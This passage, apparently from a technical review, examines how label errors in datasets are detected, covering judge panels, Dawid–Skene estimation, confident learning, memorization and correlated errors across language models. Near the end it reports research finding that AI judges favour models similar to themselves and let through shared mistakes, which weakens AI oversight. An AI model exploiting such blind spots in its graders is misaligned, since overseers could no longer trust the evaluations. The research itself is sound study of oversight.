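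The correlation among judges' votes can fall even as the votes get worse. Hossain and colleagues took ten model judges and reversed up to a fifth of the reference labels in a set of preferences. They chose pairs of replies where judges biased by reply order already favored the reply that the original label rejected. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the panel's apparent effective size from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was wrong on nearly all the altered pairs. One group of judges made the errors, and averaging the correlation over all pairs of judges hid this.

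### Estimating the truth from votes alone

If some models are more accurate than others, it makes sense to give them more weight. A team can estimate which are more accurate without knowing the right answers by using a method from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for medical records, in which several observers may record the same fact about a patient and any of them may be mistaken. The method estimates the observers' error rates and the true facts together, and people now apply it to crowd workers and models.

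The model has a frequency for each class and a table of error rates for each rater, such as how often the rater answers "no" when the truth is "yes". It assumes that raters err independently on items with the same true class. Estimation starts with a guess at each item's true class, often the majority vote, and calculates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. These two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

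For yes/no questions, three raters are just enough to estimate the model's unknowns. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of items whose answer is "yes" and two error rates for each rater. With only two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

Even with many raters, though, the votes always have two opposite explanations. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 30% of items and three raters are each right 80% of the time. They will all say "yes" on 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 15.9% of items. Now suppose the true answer is "yes" for 70% of items and the raters are each right only 20% of the time. They will all say "yes" on 0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.8³ of items, which is the same sum in a different order. Every other pattern of votes is also equally likely in both cases. No number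 of votes can distinguish competent raters from reliably wrong ones, so the analyst has to assume something more, usually that the raters are right more often than chance.

That assumption is reasonable for a panel of good models over a whole dataset, but it can be false for one type of item, and the method cannot detect when it is. On the car-wash question, six of seven models preferred walking, so the method would treat walking as the right answer and lower its rating of the model that correctly said to drive.

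Treating the label as another rater doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, a label that is right 95% of the time and five models that are each right 87.9% of the time. If all five models contradict the label, the method gives odds of over 1,000 to 1 that the label is wrong. This is the same 99.9% as in the table, and it rests on the same assumption that the models err independently.

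Kohli tested whether better weighting could make up for shared errors. On the three sets of sentence judgements, the nine-model panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voters with the same error rates would reach. The Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when the weights were calculated using the correct answers. No weighting can recover the right answer when every model makes the same mistake.

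### Noise that depends on the class or on the item

Methods for finding wrong labels also need an assumption about how the errors arise. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Yang Liu (2021) writes the probability that an item *x* of true class *k* receives the label *j* as *T*ₖⱼ(*x*). In the simplest case, this probability depends only on the class. For example, every item whose true answer is "no" might have a 5% chance of being labeled "yes", whatever the item is about. In the harder case, the probability also depends on the item, and annotators may mislabel a rare disease or an oddly worded question far more often than a routine one. Confident learning, a family of methods that looks for wrong labels using a model's predicted probabilities, assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the class.

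The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose 1,000 similar questions about an obscure tax rule are all labeled "yes", and every model answers "no" to all of them. Under the first assumption, errors might affect a random 5% of items whose true answer is "no". About 50 of the labels would then be "yes" if the models were right, so 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence that the models are wrong. But if errors can depend on the item, every label could be wrong, perhaps because the annotators all consulted the same outdated handbook.

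Either the labels are right and the models share a misconception about this rule, or the models are right and the annotators share one. More data of the same kind would not show which is true, because both explanations predict exactly the same labels and model answers, on these thousand questions and on a million more. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*.

The chance of seeing label *j* on item *x* is the sum, over every class *k*, of P(true class is *k* | *x*) × *T*ₖⱼ(*x*), where *T*ₖⱼ(*x*) is the chance that item *x* gets label *j* if its true class is *k*. One can learn at most this sum from the labels. If *T* is the same for every item, a few unknown rates have to explain the whole dataset, and items whose class is obvious can help to estimate those rates. If *T* can change with each item, any pattern of labels is consistent with there being no errors at all, and with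 many other explanations. The models' predictions help only if one assumes something about when the models are right, which is itself in dispute.

The problem can be solved in some cases, but not in general. Information beyond the original labels and predictions would rule out some explanations. Examples are a limit on how often annotators could be wrong about any one item, a sample of trusted labels, or a second set of labels from people who used different sources.

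Wrong labels on rare items are hard to find even when the errors are random. If each label for a yes/no item is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong 6% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 0.4%. This is Condorcet's theorem applied to annotators. Common types of items benefit from it because the dataset contains many similar examples, whereas an item with no similar examples has only its own label. Yang Liu proves a related result for two popular ways of correcting a learner for noisy labels. Both very probably help on items that appear often, but on rare items they have a real chance of doing more harm than memorizing the labels as given. Liu adds that error rates may well be higher for rare items, because people find them harder to recognize.

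### Rare examples and wrong labels look alike to a learner

It can be a mistake for a learner to ignore an example that contradicts everything else it has learned. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why. It treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many small groups, for example one species photographed from one angle. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. In a training set of *n* examples, many of the rare groups will appear exactly once.

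Some of these single examples come from groups that make up roughly 1 in *n* of all cases. More cases from these groups will appear, so memorizing the one example improves the learner's predictions for the whole group. Other examples come from groups so rare that another member will probably never appear, and memorizing those gains almost nothing. With only one example from each group, the learner cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it has to memorize both to avoid missing the useful ones.

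Feldman defines how much a learner has memorized an example's label as the probability that the model predicts that label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same dataset without the example. A model that predicts the label only if it has trained on the example has memorized the label.

Not memorizing can greatly increase a learner's error. Feldman proves that a learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the product of two numbers. The first is the expected number of examples that are the only one from their group and that the learner fails to fit. The second is in effect the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. For a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, the second number is about 0.47/50,000, and about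 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example has many similar examples with correct labels, the learner can infer the right answer from them, and memorizing the wrong label may do harm. If it has none, fitting the label is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, although the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. The best learner therefore memorizes some wrong labels, because it can't reject them without also rejecting correct labels on rare examples.

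If the panel's models have not trained on an item, the item's pass rate estimates the second probability in Feldman's definition. The items an all-fail filter selects have a pass rate of zero, so a similar model could learn their labels only by memorizing them. Feldman's argument supports keeping each of these items unless its label is probably wrong.

How far the argument applies to language models is less clear. It concerns learners that see the label during training, whereas a model trained with GRPO can't memorize the answer to a problem that none of its attempts solves, so the argument applies better to fine-tuning on written solutions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorizing may hurt when many labels are wrong, and questions how well some of the theoretical settings represent typical datasets. But *Memorizing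 Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of what it has memorized.

Correctly labelled rare examples and mislabelled examples differ in how they affect a model's predictions on *other* items. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that training on either kind strongly changes the model's prediction on that same example, so this measure cannot separate them. A useful rare example also helps the model get at least one test item right, which a useless or mislabelled one does not. To use this difference, a team needs test items from the same rare group whose labels it already has good reason to trust.

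## Confident learning and experiments with planted label errors

Researchers were using models to find wrong labels, mostly in photo datasets, long before anyone used panels of language models. To test a method, they often take a dataset with reliable labels and change some of them. Since they know which labels they changed, they can count how many errors the method catches and how many correct labels it discards. The reports on training pipelines don't include either count.

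### How confident learning works

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a five-step method for finding wrong labels by comparing them with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset.

1. Split the dataset into parts (they usually use four) and train a model on all but one of them. Use it to predict the probability of each class for every item in the remaining part, and repeat until every part has had its turn. This is *cross-validation*. The predictions are *out-of-sample*, because each comes from a model that did not train on that item.
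2. For each class, take the items with that label and average their predicted probabilities of belonging to the class. The average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches two thresholds, use the more probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out. Enter the counts in a table of given label against confident class.
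4. Scale each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of items with that label. The scaled table estimates how many items of each true class have each label.
5. Discard every item whose confident class differs from its label. Alternatively, use the scaled table to decide how many items to discard, and choose those whose labels have the least support from the model.

In effect, this is a contrary-majority filter with a panel of one, except that the model has learned from the labels it is checking.

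In the invented example below, six of ten images are labelled "dog" and four are labelled "fox". One of the images labelled "dog" shows a fox. Another shows a Shiba Inu, a dog breed with a fox's colouring and pointed ears, so its label is correct.

| Images | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary dogs | dog | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 |
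| Shiba Inu | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mislabelled fox | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Four foxes | fox | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |

The threshold for "dog" is 0.65, the average of the six dog probabilities in the first three rows. The threshold for "fox" is 0.75. The four ordinary dogs count as confident dogs. The Shiba Inu and the mislabelled fox, both labelled "dog", pass the fox threshold, so they count as confident foxes. Two of the four correctly labelled foxes also count as confident foxes, and the other two reach neither threshold. Scaling doubles the fox row from two to four and leaves the dog row unchanged. The method therefore estimates that two of the ten labels are wrong, when only one is, and it discards the Shiba Inu along with the mislabelled fox.

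The thresholds correct for a model that is too confident or too hesitant about a whole class, but not for a mistake about one breed within it, because the method has no record of breeds.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang saw something similar when they applied the method to Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier based on the words in each review. Most of the flags looked reasonable to them, but the classifier handled sarcasm badly. One of the twenty most suspicious labels was a one-star rating for "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b," which the method guessed should be five stars. Removing reviews like this would take away some of the best examples for teaching a classifier about sarcasm.

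### When it finds every wrong label

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under certain conditions the method flags exactly the wrong labels, and that its estimate of how often each class receives each label is then correct apart from rounding. The theorem has four conditions:

- The chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true class.
- Each label is more common among items that truly belong to its class than among items of any other class.
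- No item reaches the thresholds of two classes.
- The model's errors are small enough that no predicted probability ends up on the wrong side of a threshold.

For the last condition, the correct probability of a label is the rate at which items of that true class receive it. No dog in the example is labelled "fox", so the Shiba Inu's fox probability should be 0. The model gives 0.80, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem allows for inaccurate models, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most here, in which the model is confidently wrong about a correctly labelled item.

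The first condition excludes systematic errors on one kind of item. Suppose annotators label nearly every Shiba Inu "fox". A model trained on three quarters of the images learns this and predicts "fox" for the Shiba Inus in the remaining quarter. The predictions agree with the wrong labels, so the method flags none of them. Although cross-validation prevents a model from memorizing the label of a single image, the model can still learn a mistake that the annotators repeat. If one annotator correctly labelled a few Shiba Inus "dog", the method would flag those labels instead.

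A panel of language models has an advantage here if its members have not trained on the dataset's labels, because they cannot have learned the annotators' mistakes from those labels. They may still have learned the same mistakes from other text.

Confident learning does well when the errors are planted at random. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang changed 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method caught 86–88% of the changed labels, and 67–70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. At the lower end of both ranges, it would catch 8,600 of 10,000 wrong labels and discard about 4,200 of 40,000 correct ones, a loss rate of 11%. Training on the remaining images raised test accuracy from 78% to 91%, which clearly justified the loss. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) argues more generally that wrong labels often do more harm than the extra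 data does good. But 20% is a high error rate, and the loss rate for unusual images could be much higher than the overall 11%.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang also used ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and left its training labels unchanged. They could discard about 10% of the training images and still improve accuracy moderately. They measured accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images, which also have many wrong labels.

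### What people found when they checked the flags

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio, without planting any errors. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked the flagged items, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. From the confirmed errors, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for doodles.

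Five workers saw each flagged item, along with typical examples of the labelled class and of the class the model preferred. Each worker chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged items in a dataset were errors by this rule. The workers did not say whether the other 49% were hard, so the study does not show how many were unusual examples and how many were ordinary ones that the model got wrong.

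Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found some very unusual images among the non-errors they examined. One shows only part of an antique sewing machine. Another, labeled "airplane", shows a runway from inside the cockpit, with little of the plane in view. A classifier trained only on photographs of whole airplanes could learn a lot from that picture. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a lecture on the method, uses the same images as examples of hard items and adds that such items often have no good true label.

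*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) found the same kind of false alarm in handwriting data. It ranked handwritten lines by how badly a model's transcription matched the label, and people inspected the 50 most suspicious lines in each part of the data. Every flagged line that they did not confirm as an error was a valid but hard sample.

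The 51% figure also covers several kinds of problem. Of the 5,440 images that confident learning flagged in ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 counted as errors. A majority of workers preferred the model's label for only 1,428, or 26% of the flagged images. For 293, a majority saw neither class in the picture, and for 598 the workers reached no majority. For the remaining 597, a majority saw both classes. A picture of a hamster in a cup, for example, may be a poor item for a test that allows one answer, but the label "hamster" is not false.

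Precision, the share of flags that workers confirmed, was 90% in a set of audio clips, 20% in CIFAR-10 and 15% in the handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and the digits also had the lowest rates of confirmed errors, which lowers precision.

Workers spent about five seconds on each image and sometimes trusted the model too much. In one case, they accepted "scorpion" as the correction for an image wrongly labelled "tick", but Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller identified the animal as a camel spider. They therefore had experts examine 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, at most one of each per class. The experts spent over a minute on each image, looked up unfamiliar classes and discussed their disagreements.

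The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged images, close to the workers' figure for the same images. They preferred the model's label for only 18%, compared with the workers' 25%. They also found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which made up 89% of the validation set and so contained most of the problems. The experts' rates imply that confident learning found only about a quarter of the problems in ImageNet, and about 40% of the cases in which the model's preferred label was clearly right. In CIFAR-10, confident learning had found 86–88% of the planted errors. The datasets and models differ, but a gap this wide suggests that real errors are much harder to find than random ones.

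One reason is that models learn the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller took 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested them on the 1,428 images for which workers preferred a different label from the original. NASNet-large repeated the wrong original label on 20% of the images, the highest rate of the 34. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, did so on 7%, and it also matched the workers' label more often (82% against 66%). Larger networks seem to fit the patterns in wrong labels more closely, although the study does not establish the cause. These figures probably understate the problem, because the images were selected using disagreements between their labels and the predictions of a third network, ResNet-50. Any wrong label that ResNet-50 had learned to repeat with confidence was unlikely to be included.

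### Following an item through training

Confident learning uses only a model's final predictions. Other methods follow each item over many *epochs*, or passes through the training data, because a neural network usually learns common patterns first and memorizes exceptions later. A wrong label on an ordinary image is an exception, so the network learns it late. It also learns rare and difficult images late, so these methods can mistake them for wrong labels.

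*Dataset Cartography* (2020) measures confidence, the average probability that a model assigns to an item's label during training. The project flipped some labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentence puzzles, retrained a language model on the altered set and used the resulting confidence scores to train a simple detector of flipped labels. On the original data, the detector flagged only 31 puzzles. A similar experiment on SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs, flagged 15,000. A detector trained this way learns to tell flipped labels from typical correct ones, but not from correct labels on hard items unless someone picks out hard items for it to train on.

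Pleiss and colleagues proposed the *area under the margin* (AUM) in 2020. It is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. A low or negative average means that the model scored another class higher for much of training.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured what AUM and similar methods do to hard items. They took a set of photographs in 200 classes and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five rates of wrong labels, up to 40%. About 20% of all labels were wrong. They made classes harder in three separate experiments:

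- In the first, the hardest classes had one sixteenth as many images as the easiest.
- In the second, the hardest classes contained only distinct photographs, and easier classes contained more and more altered copies of the same few.
- In the third, they changed the pixels of images in the harder classes to bring them closer to the point at which a well-trained classifier would change its answer.

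In the table, "caught" is the share of wrong labels that each filter discarded, and "lost" is the share of correctly labelled images in the hardest classes that it also discarded.

| Filter | Few images | Varied images | Borderline images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, worse half | 69% caught, 97% lost | 73% caught, 62% lost | 82% caught, 54% lost |
| AUM, worse half | 86% caught, 99.9% lost | 90% caught, 63% lost | 99% caught, 49% lost |
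| Total loss over training, two groups | 52% caught, 88% lost | 63% caught, 31% lost | 97% caught, 30% lost |
| Forouzesh and Thiran's method | 46% caught, 39% lost | 43% caught, 32% lost | 68% caught, 23% lost |

*Loss* measures how badly a prediction fits the label. Forouzesh and Thiran set the cut-off for the first two filters at the median, so these filters discard the worse half of the dataset. Discarding half the images at random would lose 50% of the hard ones. AUM did no better than random on borderline images, and it discarded nearly every correctly labelled image in the rarest classes.

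Their own method also measures, midway through training, how far the network's internal representation of each image is from the average for its labelled class. Correctly labelled hard images move closer to that average during training, while mislabelled ones often don't. The method combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted the given label. It keeps more hard items than the AUM filter in all three experiments, but it misses over half the wrong labels in two of them.

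A filter that leaves more wrong labels can still lead to a better classifier. In the experiment with few images, two of the filters kept almost the same number of images (25,600 and 25,700). After filtering by total loss over training, 88% of the remaining labels were correct, and a classifier trained on them scored 30.3%. After Forouzesh and Thiran's method, only 83% were correct, but the classifier scored 34.9%. It probably did better because their method had kept 61% of the correctly labeled images in the rarest classes, compared with 12% for total loss. The test set was balanced, so the rare classes counted as much as the common ones. In the other two experiments, filtering by total loss gave slightly better classifiers.

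The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the signal. Forouzesh and Thiran also used CIFAR-10N, in which human annotators relabelled the CIFAR-10 images and got about 9% wrong. A filter that discards half of this dataset must discard at least four correct labels for every wrong one, whatever signal it uses. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common benchmark for cleaning methods because earlier evaluations were too inconsistent for practitioners to tell which method to choose.

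The losses in rare classes fit Yang Liu's and Feldman's arguments about rare examples, because a filter that discards whatever the model learns last removes the examples the model would have had to memorize.

### Signals that separate hard items from wrong labels

A better signal would distinguish rare items from wrong labels. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) looked for one in how networks forget. They split a dataset in half and trained a network on the first half until it predicted every given label, including the wrong ones. They then continued training on only the second half and recorded when the network stopped predicting each label from the first.

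The network forgets wrong labels quickly and correct labels on rare items slowly. This is probably because the second half contains many correctly labelled images similar to a mislabelled one, and training on them restores the right answer. It contains few images similar to a rare one, so little of the new training contradicts the label the network memorized.

When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were changed at random, the method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 94% of the time. Measures based only on the first half of training did so between 58% and 90% of the time. Maini and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, a language model, with sentences from film reviews. They list ten sentences that BERT forgot early, all of which had wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" was labeled "positive".

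These experiments leave out the hardest case, a wrong label on a rare item. Nothing in the second half of the data would contradict that label either, so the network should forget it slowly, as it does a correct label on a rare item. Maini and colleagues planted errors only in the common groups of the artificial data they used to compare kinds of item.

In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) measure how long a network takes to learn each item's label reliably, recording the first epoch by which it has predicted the label for several epochs in a row. They discard the items it learns last, train a new network on the rest and repeat. Each round discards only a small share, so the new network gets another chance to learn hard items from cleaner data. They try to keep hard items because models need to memorize examples from small groups, a point for which they cite Feldman and Zhang (2020).

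Yuan and colleagues used the method to reduce the share of wrong labels in several datasets from about 40% to 20%. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it also discarded 1.1% of the correct labels when the errors were random and 8.0% when the chance of an error depended on the image. They could not measure the loss rate for hard images because they had no independent definition of "hard". But the method discards the images the network learns last, so the losses probably fall mainly on hard images. If hard images made up a tenth of the correctly labelled images and accounted for all the losses, an overall loss rate of 8% would mean losing 80% of the hard images.

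Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, select correctly labelled items by how the network's confidence changes during training instead of by its level. Early in training, a network may assign a low probability to the correct label of an odd-looking dog, but that probability usually rises faster than the probability of any other class. If a picture labelled "dog" really shows a cat, the probability of "cat" usually rises faster than that of "dog". After each epoch, they calculate the gap between the probability of an item's label and that of every other class. If a statistical test indicates that all the gaps are growing, they keep the item, even if its loss is high.

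Pan and colleagues use this test to keep items that another filter would discard. On CIFAR-100, a common filter based on loss kept an average of 69% of the correct labels across four kinds of error. Adding confidence tracking raised that average to 82%, and they report that the selected labels remained about as reliable as before.

The test works only if each item is more likely to have its true label than any other label. If annotators label most Shiba Inus "fox", the probability of "fox" will rise fastest, and the test will keep the wrong labels.

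Trends like these may also help to interpret a low pass rate. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty could not reliably distinguish mislabelled pictures of skin lesions from hard ones with correct labels, but that the history of its predictions was more useful. The model's prediction typically matched the label in only some epochs for hard, correctly labelled images, and in few or none for mislabelled ones. By this standard, an item that a model solves occasionally is more likely to have a correct label than one it never solves.

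These methods need a model that trains on the label, so they suit supervised fine-tuning better than RLVR. The closest equivalent in RLVR is to check whether a model's pass rate on an item it has never solved rises as it trains on other problems, as Yang and colleagues did with their excluded software tasks.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Most items are ordinary, so a random error usually affects an ordinary item. It is easy to find because the dataset contains many similar items with correct labels. People more often mislabel items that are blurred, unusual or close to the line between two classes. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) also predicts that mislabelled items will be difficult to classify. Forouzesh and Thiran varied difficulty and the rate of wrong labels independently, which let them measure the effect of each but removed the link between difficulty and mislabelling.

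In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, high loss was a much weaker sign of a wrong label when the errors depended on the image than when they were random. They made 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong and ranked the images by loss. With random errors, 85% of the 5,000 images with the highest loss had wrong labels. With errors that depended on the image, only 43% did, barely more than the 40% expected from picking images at random. When they ranked the images by their own measure instead, the share fell only from 99% to 92%.

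Pan and colleagues offer an explanation. Random errors pull a network in different directions, so it learns them slowly. But if many images of trucks are labeled "automobile", they all pull the network the same way, and it learns the wrong label about as easily as a right one. In their experiments, adding confidence tracking to AUM made almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the errors were random, but raised it from 61.3% to 63.8% when the planted errors replaced labels with those of similar classes.

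Planted errors also tend to be far more common than real ones, which inflates the share of flags that are right. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed, at least two thirds of confident learning's flags were right. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, workers confirmed 54 of 275 flags, or 20%, and preferred the model's label in only 18 cases. However, planting errors may exaggerate the share of correct labels that the method discards. Wrong labels make the model less accurate, so its predictions conflict with more of the correct labels. Confident learning discarded about 11% of the correct labels in the planted experiment, but its mistaken flags covered only about 2% of the original test set.

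If real errors cluster on hard items, discarding hard items is less wasteful than experiments with planted errors suggest. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 items has 500 wrong labels and 300 hard items, and a filter discards all the hard items. If the errors are random, about 15 of the hard items have wrong labels, and the filter also discards about 285 correct labels. If annotators got half of the hard items wrong, the filter discards 150 wrong labels and 150 correct ones. The loss rate for hard items is 100% either way, but flag precision among them rises from 5% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues' software tasks may be such a case, since most of the never-solved ones had faulty tests. But clustering also makes it harder to build a filter that removes the wrong labels on hard items and keeps the correct ones, and experiments with random errors can't show whether a filter can do this.

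Some researchers use more realistic errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tests detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple rules, such as assigning a topic when a keyword appears. Most of the errors are on items that the rules cover poorly or give conflicting labels, which is closer to how inexpert annotators make mistakes.

Language models now label many datasets, and their mistakes are not random either. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) tested several methods that replace suspect labels, using data that included AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. A language model had labelled the stories and got 19% wrong. One existing method, SIDYP, raised the error rate to 29.9%, so for every 1,000 stories it must have replaced at least 109 correct labels with wrong ones, and more if it also fixed some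 of the original errors. The paper's own method, CANOLA, reduced error rates by about 25% on average across the datasets and types of error tested.

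## How often models give the same wrong answer

When two language models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two leaderboards that publish each model's answer to every question. HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often their wrong answers matched on the questions both had missed. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models choosing among these at random would match a third of the time.

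| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

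The last three rows come from a regression and show how much each factor adds to agreement when the others stay the same. On Helm, accuracy added much more than a shared developer did. Two models from different developers can still make nearly all the same errors, in which case a panel that includes both effectively counts one vote twice. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

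How often two models give the same wrong answer does not determine how often a larger panel will. Suppose that every question has one tempting wrong option, and that a model that misses the question chooses it about 75% of the time. Two models that both miss a question will then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, and five models that all miss it will do so about 25% of the time. Now suppose instead that on 40% of questions, all models that miss the question choose the same wrong option, and that on the rest they choose among the wrong options at random. Pairs still match 60% of the time, but all five models match 41% of the time.

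Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with human ratings for 450 of the pairings. For a typical pair of models, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. As with preference judgements, some of these deviations may reflect the human raters' tastes rather than model errors.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

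Agreement among wrong answers leaves out how often two models miss the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both, called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA uses the average over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach:

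expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is agreement on the correct option. The second is agreement on a wrong option, assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models would, positive for models that agree more often, and never above 1.

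For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, overall and within individual subjects, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

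CAPA can be positive partly because the same questions are hard for both models. The formula uses each model's average accuracy, as if every question were equally hard. Suppose two models are always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half, with independent errors on each question. They share no misconception, but their CAPA is 0.15. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend. Whether models fail together because of shared difficulty or shared misconceptions hardly matters for an all-fail filter, because it loses correct labels in both cases.

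Shared errors also weaken the checks a team might run on a filter. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, less accurate models scored too high, because the grading model marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without seeing the labels, and each gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

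### How wrong labels imitate shared errors

All of these measurements depend on labels, and wrong labels can make accurate models look as if they share errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong labels, and two models each find the true answer 95% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both models would give the true answer on about 27 of the mislabeled questions and be marked wrong, but they would give the same wrong answer on only about one of the other 970.

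1. On the 970 questions with correct labels, both models are wrong 0.05² of the time, or on 2.4 questions. Their answers match on a third of these, or 0.8.
2. On the 30 questions with wrong labels, a model matches the label only if it happens to make the same mistake, which it does 1.7% of the time. Both models therefore count as wrong on 29.0 questions.
3. On 27.1 of those 29.0 questions the two models give the same answer, which is nearly always the true one.
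4. In total, both models count as wrong on 31.4 questions and agree on 27.9 of them, or 89%.

With correct labels, the figure would be 33%. The same 30 wrong labels have much less effect on weaker models, because they make many more real errors and agree on the true answer less often.

| Accuracy of both models | Measured agreement when both are "wrong" | Measured CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
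| 80% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.35 |

With correct labels, every row would show 33% and 0. Wrong labels alone can therefore make agreement rise with accuracy, the trend that both studies report.

Wrong labels cannot explain most of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found on the HuggingFace leaderboard, however. Its 12,032 questions come from MMLU-Pro, which was hard for the models of the time. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the stronger ones, scored 51% on the part of MMLU-Pro that Goel and colleagues used to test judges. If two independent models were right half the time on ten-option questions and 5% of the labels were wrong, they would agree on 14% of their apparent errors, compared with 11% if every label were correct. The measured average was 42%. Wrong labels matter much more on tests where models answer nearly every question correctly, so anyone who repeats these measurements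 with today's best models needs cleaner labels than the original studies did.

Both studies report their main results using the published labels. Land and Bikel found wrong labels in MMLU-Pro, some of which had passed unchanged into later benchmarks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures how strongly repeated judgements by seven models depend on one another. It also treats human labels as correct, but notes that some apparent model errors may be annotation errors.

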